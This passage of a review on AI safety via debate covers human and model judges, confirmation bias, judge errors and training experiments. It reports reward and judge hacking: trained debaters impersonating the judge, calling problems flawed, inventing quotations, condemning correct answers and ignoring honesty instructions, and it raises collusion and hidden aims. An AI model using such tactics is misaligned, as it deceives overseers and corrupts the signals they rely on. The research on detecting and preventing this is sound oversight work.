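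Among the other model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = .044). Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not change significantly, and all of them finished far above the human judges' 57.6%. The title best fits the three small open models, which all became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To make the starting points more similar, the researchers also gave models a true or false general belief in their instructions, which lowered the models' initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised accuracy by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about seven for GPT-4o, both statistically significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 barely changed on average, but became less accurate when their instructions contained the false belief. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but to change its mind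 if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect how models handle these conflicting requests. The mixed results are a reason to be cautious about replacing people with models as judges, but they don't show that debate helps only people.

### Trusting the model being judged

People can also start with a belief about the AI itself. If a model is usually right, a judge who knows its answer may look for reasons to agree. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a form of open consultancy.

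In this experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. They first estimated the probability of each answer, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

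GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. On average, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when they were wrong. Several participants said they had concluded that the model was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

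Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already thinks. But some of the increase may be reasonable. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes one in five of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding no problem should then raise a person's confidence in an answer from 75% to about 79%. The increase is misplaced when the model is wrong, but the person cannot tell when that is.

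Debate relies on the same inference, but an equally capable opponent looks for the errors. That opponent should miss fewer legal errors than a freelancer with 20 minutes and no legal training, who will miss most of them. The experiment therefore shows the problem debate is meant to solve, but it did not include a debate.

In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them also read one argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. So even with an argument for each answer, people did no better than the model they were supposed to check.

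The researchers also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, people were right more often when they talked to the model less. This could be because they answered when they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said. That strategy produces good scores without any checking, but it becomes less useful as oversight when models know more than people do.

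Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as adviser in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. They also point out that a judge may guess the model's view without being told. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy may already expect it to be safe because it has been right about so much else. In most debate experiments, judges do not know which side the model would have chosen, so they cannot defer to it in this way.

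### Errors that judges share

Judges' biases matter more to debate than their random mistakes. Developers can average out random mistakes by repeating the debate or asking several people to judge it. But if nearly all judges make the same error, a debater can learn to rely on it, as Alice could if every judge believed that 15 is prime.

According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. On this view, the performance that matters is on the claims a debater can steer judges towards. It may be much worse than their average performance, and no experiment with fixed questions measures it.

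The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. It describes the ideal evaluation as a large tree of questions, with people answering the ones at the ends of the branches. Choices such as when to consult people and how to train them are part of the tree's design, so a debate that imitates the tree perfectly would also reproduce its errors.

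Whether a jury helps depends on how often its members are right and how independent they are. These figures assume that every member has the same accuracy and errs independently.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 44% | 41% | 37% |

A majority vote makes whichever answer the judges already tend to choose more likely to win. If a shared bias makes most of them wrong on a question, adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely.

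To test voting, Carro and colleagues later sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This was the highest result for people in the study, but it amounted to only two more correct groups than the unweighted vote.

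Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than from voting. In the three experiments that supplied the participants, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. Even with weighted voting, groups in which most members held the false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time.

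In one experiment, participants talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, but they became more confident.

With models, the effect of discussion depended on who was on the panel. The researchers gave the members different beliefs, so that a narrow majority of each panel held either the true or the false view. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When members did not have to agree, those in the minority were three times as likely as those in the majority to change their answer, and they gave up right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones.

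Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity mattered. The result offers some support for diverse panels, but none for adding more copies of the same judge.

### Persuasion without an equal opponent

Separate research measures how well AI changes people's minds. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which language models were highly persuasive in one-to-one conversations, especially when the models tailored their arguments to the person. If AI can persuade people this easily, human judges may seem unfit to decide a debate.

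When a lone speaker changes judges' opinions, the result neither supports nor refutes debate by itself. On a political question with no agreed answer, a change of opinion can't be counted as correct or incorrect, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Even on a factual question, the result is closer to one about consultancy. The central claim of the 2018 proposal is about how honest and dishonest speakers differ when an equally able opponent can reply. A model that is equally persuasive for true and false claims when it speaks alone might lose more often with the false ones once an opponent can point out their flaws. It might also win with both, by using techniques that no reply can undo.

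To find out, researchers need questions with known answers and must give each side the same means of persuasion. The persona experiment did this for tailoring, since both GPT-4o debaters knew whom they were addressing. Accuracy was only 1.2 points higher than when neither knew, so tailoring by both sides did not noticeably mislead these model judges. The outcome can differ when only one side uses a technique. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical manipulation moved human verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it, in debates the researchers had screened for their power to sway model judges.

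None of these debaters had been trained against their judges. GPT-4o mostly argued from conflicting evidence and seldom tried to build rapport or appeal to emotion. Training a model to win would reward whichever appeals work, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judge hacking as the default outcome of such training unless the rules restrict the debaters.

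## Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a source of reward, so experiments need to test how a model behaves after long training on judges' verdicts. Debates between models without this training can't show that. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict in 85% of such debates, and the debaters benefit from its errors only by chance. Training would reward a debater each time it won because of an error, so whatever caused the error would become more common, and the judge may soon be right much less often.

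This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When the reward comes from a judge, this is called judge hacking. Most of the experiments below use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward is another model's rating of the output. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trace the method to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues and ask whether it can replace human feedback. A model can score far more attempts than people can, but if the judge never changes, a trick that fools it once will probably keep working. A commenter in the forum discussion *How many alignment techniques presuppose an AI being motivated by the training signal* describes debate as an attempt to write down "a less hackable reward function".

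### Self-play on hidden stories

In Anthropic's 2023 runs, debaters trained by reinforcement learning won more often, but their skill had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. The first paper to report that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate was *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at New York University. Their debaters argued assigned sides of questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater gave two speeches and saw the opponent's first speech before writing its second.

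The debater was Llama3-8B, a small open model. The researchers first trained it to imitate transcripts of the student debates and of the GPT-4 debates run by Khan and colleagues. They then used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that takes pairs of outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the better one:

1. The model debates a copy of itself, and the researchers pick one side to train.
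2. At each of that side's turns, the model writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. At the end of every branch, the judge states its confidence in that side's answer. A speech's score is the average confidence over the branches that follow it.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the speech with the higher score.

Standard DPO uses only the fact that one speech beat the other. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches have scores r₁ and r₂, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

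1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

Scores of 0.70 and 0.50 give a preference of about 80%, while scores of 0.60 and 0.58 give only 53%. The model therefore learns little from near ties, where the judge's small preference may be noise.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. Before fine-tuning, its stated probabilities were too extreme, and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time even though half of them defended the wrong answer. The researchers never trained the judge on the new debaters' speeches, and they did not use the correct answers to reward the debaters.

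The researchers tested the debaters on 433 questions. Against other versions of itself saved during training, the model won 31% of its debates before DPO and 67% after. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, or about 17 questions. Consultants also became more convincing with training. The judge accepted their answers 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy with consultants showed no trend.

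Arnesen and colleagues also added two versions of consultancy to find out which part of debate helped. The table gives averages over the checkpoints saved during training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately; the researchers average the two verdicts | 72% |
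| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, by consultants who never see each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, by debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Debate scored nine points higher than single consultancy. Double consultancy, in which neither side can reply to the other, scored seven points higher, so most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. The researchers found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts, which would also explain why a second round of speeches did not help.

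Training against an opponent seemed to teach better habits. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before DPO. The trained consultant quoted fewer than before, though the drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, also judged the speeches. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned to argue in ways that other judges also found convincing, while the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

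The gain in accuracy is small, and in earlier experiments with one speech per side, the same team had also seen accuracy rise with skill in consultancy. The judge was a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having the story. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment could not show whether training makes a model choose right answers, which is the goal of the 2018 proposal.

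### Best-of-N for every speaker

Researchers must let a model write its own answers to find out whether training improves them. They can then measure the proposer's accuracy (the share of its answers that are correct) as well as the judge's. In 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment did this without training any models. They instead used best-of-N selection for every speaker in a proposer-critic debate.

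For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals of each critique. For every combination, a weaker open model then gave the probability that the solution was right. Sampling all the speeches took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per problem.

With the full set of scores, the researchers could calculate what selection would do at any strength. Suppose they rank 50 solutions from worst to best and pick the best of n random draws. The solution with rank k then has a probability of

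(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

of being the one they pick. When n is 1, every solution has a 2% chance. When n is 10, the top solution has an 18% chance and the worst almost none. The calculation starts with the last speaker. In a debate without rebuttals, it shifts probability towards the critiques that most lower the judge's score, works out how well each solution survives them on average, and then shifts probability towards the solutions that survive best.

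Gould and colleagues used 28 problems from LiveCodeBench (programming), miniF2F (formal mathematical proofs in the language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Without a critic, stronger selection led to judge hacking on the programming problems, where solutions won more often but were less accurate. It raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs.

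Debates use more computation than a single answer, so the researchers also let the proposer use as much extra computation for thinking as the longest critique and rebuttal took. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs.

Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques was not clearly better than using an ordinary critique from a model told to criticise. If this held generally, developers could get most of the benefit by adding a fixed critic, and competition between two improving players would matter little. But the estimates are noisy, and Gould and colleagues say they can't rule out a small benefit from better critiques. They suggest that a trained critic may become useful only after the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one.

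Best-of-N also cannot learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, whereas reinforcement learning can discover that a certain phrase pleases the judge and use it on every problem. The researchers therefore consider success with best-of-N necessary for success in training, but not enough to predict it.

### A critic that rejects right answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The same model learned both to propose solutions and to criticise them. Debates had either two or four turns, and the critic always spoke last. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses this work as the closest to its own.

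The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. It ended higher with debate than when the judge saw only the proposer's case, but lower than when the reward came from the true answers. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, the methods did not differ clearly, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

In the four-turn debates, the weaker judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, calling even correct ones incomplete or inadequate. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn, then criticized the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

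The proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more and more correct work, probably because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, right solutions are still reinforced more often than wrong ones. The proposer can therefore improve even when the judge rejects nearly everything, as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions slightly more often than right ones.

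These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers say they spent more effort on the debate instructions than on the baseline instructions, so the accuracy gain is tentative. The critic's behaviour is better established because they saw it with both judges, though it appeared more slowly with the stronger one.

### A stronger model and a weaker judge

Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these experiments, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below this and soon scored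 higher.

In the main version of the debate, a single model plays both Alice and Bob:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. Different runs limited it to 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
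4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the shared model, using roughly half of each batch for each role.

In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. Another run replaced the judge with a program that compared her answer with the correct one, to estimate how well the model could do with perfect rewards. The other runs used the correct answers only to measure progress.

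| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with Bob's critique | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Perfect rewards beat the baseline by 4.67 points (77.30 − 72.63), and debate beat it by 2.11 points (74.74 − 72.63). The researchers therefore say that debate recovers 45% of the gap (2.11 / 4.67).

That percentage is much less certain than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. The true-answer figure comes from a single run, with an error margin of about 1.5 points. Debate's share of the gap would be 67% if the real value were 1.5 points lower, and 34% if it were 1.5 points higher. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used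 the correct answers to pick each run's best moment. Debate stayed near its peak for longer, so it had more chances to produce a high score by luck.

### The judge over the course of training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider the stability of accuracy under debate more important than the two-point gain. In the baseline, accuracy climbed, then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This stability matters when developers have no correct answers to check against, because they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training in time.

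To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. Write TP for right answers that the judge accepts, TN for wrong answers it rejects, FP for wrong answers it accepts and FN for right answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. These invented numbers show how the score exposes judge hacking. In both rows, Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right.

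| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Late in training | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

Alice is no better at mathematics, but her reward has risen by a third. The judge's accuracy still looks tolerable because most of her answers are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls much further because the judge has almost stopped distinguishing her correct answers from her incorrect ones.

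In the baseline, MCC fell steadily. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a reviewer, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the impersonation was absent late in training.

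Some of this difference may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep two-player training stable. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so Alice had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. She still reached a higher accuracy than in the baseline, so the slower training did not keep her from learning. A baseline with the same learning rate and batch split would show how much of the protection came from Bob.

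Other ways of helping the judge failed. Asking it to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. Preliminary debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and the researchers conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. This contradicts the best-of-N result, where a frozen critic was enough. Both could be right if a frozen critic works until the proposer learns to get past it. Selecting among 50 solutions to one problem gives the proposer little chance to learn that.

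The researchers also checked for the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared, by matching versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training against each other. Both improved early and then roughly leveled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

### An extra round for a weaker judge

In the inference-only debates about code, a second round of speeches changed almost nothing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at first found the same in training, where letting Alice answer Bob's critique brought no advantage with their standard judge.

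They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem alone. This time both MCC and Alice's accuracy held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no debate. With the weakened judge and a rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the standard judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate, which suggests that how fast MCC falls matters more than where it starts.

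This is some of the better evidence that a longer debate can make up for a weaker judge, as the 2018 theory suggests. But the researchers weakened the judge artificially by taking away its room to think, and it may still have had knowledge it could use to follow an explanation. The speeches were also poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did after a critique alone.

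### Players told to mislead

The next experiment tested whether the reward could correct a model that starts out trying to do the wrong thing. The researchers told Alice to give a wrong final answer. Early in training she obeyed, making careless leaps and drawing conclusions that did not follow from her own work. In one solution she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, and her peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice without the instruction.

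The baseline also overrode the instruction without debate, in about the first 20% of training in the version with the weakened judge, and then began to hack the judge. So debate again helped by keeping the judge more reliable afterwards. When the researchers also told Bob to lead the weakened judge to wrong verdicts, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge did worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as before. Wells and colleagues also saw the proposer improve while the judge was misled.

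The researchers acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. The model had no lasting reason to follow it, and solving the problem was the easier way to win. A model with a hidden aim might also give correct answers while training rewards them and behave differently later. In a post about the paper, the team adds that two debaters who are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, and proposes starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned.

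### What Bob learned

Bob earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, including a correct one. In most runs he had an "Honest Broker" instruction to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, when he behaved the same as he did under an instruction to argue against Alice every time. The reward had overridden his instruction to be honest, as it had Alice's instruction to be wrong.

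In his better critiques, he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. In others, he complained about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints occasionally won him a few of the eight verdicts, but seldom a majority. When he could write up to 150 words, he became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes won most of the debates.

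Without a limit on the length of critiques, the critic won nearly every time. In preliminary runs, the critiques grew longer and longer because the judge favoured length, and according to the team's post, Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues therefore expect judge hacking by default. Their main result thus depends on a length limit that they found by trial and error. The limit worked at all three lengths they tried, but they could tell that it worked because they had the correct answers to check against.

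The 150-word limit may also keep Bob from fully explaining a subtle error in a long solution. If the judge then accepts the solution, training rewards the error.

The post partly defends Bob's behaviour, arguing that his honesty does not matter as long as he makes Alice's answers more accurate, since developers would use only her first answer after training. It compares him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But it also says that his surface-level tricks do not inspire confidence and lists them among the main problems to solve.

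Another experiment suggests that Bob's main difficulty was getting the judge to accept the truth. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may be too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about inference-only experiments, advises developers to check that the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors before they use debate to set rewards. Bob's results suggest that a critic who can recognise errors may still struggle to convince the judge of them.

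The task added to this difficulty because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still reach a right answer. Even if Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, one false step settles the dispute.

Different rules might give the critic better incentives. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to state probabilities instead of attacking the argument. Guan and Hou (2026) trained a version of it in *When Debate Fails* and report that it failed to produce truthful reasoning. However, their model had only about one billion parameters and may have been too weak to follow the protocol.

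### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

Each team trained a single model to act as both proposer and critic in debates about competition mathematics, with a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues found that the judge got worse under debate, while Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that it held steady.

The Google DeepMind team's explanation is that the earlier task was too easy. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions, and the team thinks this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The DeepMind team used more capable models and problems that left room to improve, and it updated all of the model's parameters. An easy task could plausibly make the critic dishonest, because if nearly every solution is right, the critic has few real errors to find and can win only by inventing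 some.

But the difficulty of the problems can't be the whole explanation. In the Google DeepMind team's preliminary runs, the critic took over once its critiques had no length limit. Wells and colleagues set no comparably tight limit on the critique. The DeepMind team's short word limits may therefore explain more of the difference than the difficulty does.

The judge may also matter. Flash Lite reasoned at length about each solution, and the reward averaged eight of its verdicts. When the researchers turned off its reasoning, it was easily swayed by Bob's bluffs, much as Llama had been by Qwen's harsh language. Speaking last explains less, because the critic spoke last in both teams' main experiments. It could still have made the four-turn debates worse, since the critic could pretend to agree and then attack.

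The two papers' results agree more than their titles suggest. In both, a critic led to more accurate proposals than a weak judge did alone. They differ on whether the judge's verdicts remained trustworthy, which matters more for using the debate itself to check an answer than for keeping only the trained proposer. Nobody has yet run both sets of problems with the same models, judge and word limits to find out which of these differences caused the disagreement.

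### What developers have said about using it

Several developers have described debate as a possible part of training. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan to train the debaters and the judge together by reinforcement learning. Under this plan, a debate could end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, so that an obfuscated argument would not force a verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate training to argue that a system is safe. The argument relies on the debates rewarding honesty, so that the system learns to be honest in training.

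Google DeepMind's researchers have been the most specific about how they would use debate in training. In 2024, a member of the team wrote in a forum discussion that they imagined people judging the debates when aligning a model in practice, and would want much more validation before using language models as judges. In the 2026 post, the team expects current models to provide rewards for training the next generation, partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The team plans to try debate on "fuzzy" tasks, such as writing or open-ended research, where no program can check the answer. The post describes a research plan and doesn't say that Google has trained a released model this way.

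One obstacle is the computing resources that debate training requires. It needed more steps to reach its peak, and using separate models for Alice and Bob would double the memory. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Speaking about safety work in general, he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that working out what to do is less of a challenge than implementing it under a frontier company's competing constraints.

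Results from research models may also fail to carry over to production models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an oversight method other than debate, for using a weak model to teach a stronger one. The method worked well in a controlled experiment at Anthropic but had no effect on the company's production models.

AI critics are already in daily use outside debate. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reports that an OpenAI model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. The reviewer and the model that writes the code are both part of OpenAI's Codex, which resembles pairing a proposer with a critic. But the reviewer's purpose is to help people check code, and the talk does not describe training the two to compete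 for a judge's verdict.

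## How far the experiments test the original argument

Irving and colleagues left two questions for experiments to answer: whether near-optimal debaters would be honest in front of human judges, and whether practical machine learning could produce such debaters. The training experiments used models as judges and bear mainly on the second question. The PSPACE theorem is proven, but real debates may not meet its conditions closely enough for its conclusion to apply.

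### The conditions compared

| Kind of experiment | Near-optimal play | Last step the judge can check | Claims fixed in advance | Narrowing to one point | Free choice of side | Debaters out-reason the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image games with a machine judge | Yes | No | In some versions | No | In the 2026 study | No |
| Physics debates at OpenAI | No | Sometimes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
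| Hidden stories | No | Wording of quotations only | The answer only | No | No | Rarely |
| Visible problems, untrained debaters | No | Sometimes | The answer only | No | In some designs | In some pairs |
| Maths debates, trained debaters | Partly | No | The solution only | No | The proposer only | Slightly |
| Recursive debates about stories | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The image games came closest to optimal play, but they contained no language. Language debaters are much further from optimal. Geoffrey Irving, the 2018 paper's first author, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours over dozens of points. He concludes that experiments are "not in the right regime yet". This fits the many studies in which another round of debate changed nothing, though a rebuttal did help a weakened judge in the Google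 DeepMind training runs.

In the theorem, the judge only has to decide one small point correctly at the end. Irving and colleagues imagined this even in a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that a particular lemma is false, Bob says that it follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may be able to check that inference without knowing what the terms mean. For example, if both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, the judge can see that the free functor must be unique too, even with no idea what a free functor is.

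Few of the experiments end on a single point that the judge can check and that settles the question. Software could verify that a quotation was genuine, but not that it meant what the debater claimed. In the maths debates with trained debaters, the judge had to decide whether a final answer was right, and a flawed step does not prove that the answer is wrong. Code comes closer, because one failing input can show that a program is wrong.

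Whether a debate narrows to a single step also depends on how the judge treats the rest of it. In the 2018 game, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others stand. Without this rule, the debaters would have to answer every argument and could not follow a single path down the tree. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, a judge may still be tempted to believe the moving one.

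In most language experiments, the judge weighs the whole debate instead. Anthropic deliberately left the tree out of its agenda. Samuel Bowman called the agenda a fork of the 2018 ideas when he presented it in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Each side in these debates has to keep to its answer, but no rule stops it from contradicting its other claims. The maths critic exploited this when it agreed with a solution in its first turn and attacked it in its last.

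Letting debaters choose their side was also meant to let them admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who could defend the claim that a question was too hard to settle. For example, Alice might claim that a game will go on too long for a 100-move debate to resolve. She and Bob then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to finish the game and Alice trying to delay. If the game is still going, she has made her case. Debaters can't make this kind of claim when they must defend one of two fixed answers. Elasky and Nakasako did let their judge reject both solutions, but after a debate it approved most of the wrong ones.

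The condition that matters most for supervising advanced AI is that the debaters reason better than the judge. In the story debates, the judge's main disadvantage was not having the text, and in one study the judge was a more capable model than the debaters. The model in the Google DeepMind training runs started out slightly worse than its judge at the maths problems. In the proposer-critic study, the debaters solved 8 to 50 percentage points more of the problems than the judge, depending on the pair.

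The physics debates followed the structure of the original argument most closely. They broke down because the debaters could not play optimally, as the original argument requires; an optimal debater would have found the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The clearest successes came from looser designs, but this does not show that structure does harm, because the OpenAI team set a much stricter standard than most later teams, which tested only whether debate beat a baseline.

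### Debates that reveal facts

A different theory may describe some of these experiments better. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simple game called feature debate, which they based on the MNIST experiment. A world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a quantity f that depends on the features and also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 or 0. The game has four steps:

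1. Both debaters see every feature. They state their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each. After N rounds, the judge has seen 2N features.
3. The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the start, and works out the expected value of f given the revealed features. Call this estimate f̂.
4. The first debater scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second scores the negative of this.

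The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins. If the estimate is 0.8 and the answers are 1 and 0.5, the first debater scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Kovařík and Carey assume that nobody lies about a feature, because the judge can verify one feature per debate and would penalise a lie that the opponent pointed out.

A debate is called truth-promoting if every optimal strategy leads to a right answer. This is a demanding standard, since some theorems about debate show only that honesty is one of the winning strategies. The standard also concerns which answers debaters choose, and most experiments that assign sides do not measure this.

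Truth wins in this sense if the answer depends on no more than N features. Either debater can then reveal all of them in N turns, whatever the opponent does. Revealing them makes the judge's estimate exact, which helps a debater who gave the right answer.

With fewer rounds, the judge may learn very little. Suppose three fair coins have landed heads, heads and tails, and the question is whether most show heads.

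| What the judge has seen | Judge's probability that most show heads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One head | 75% |
| One head and the tail | 50% |
| Both heads | 100% |

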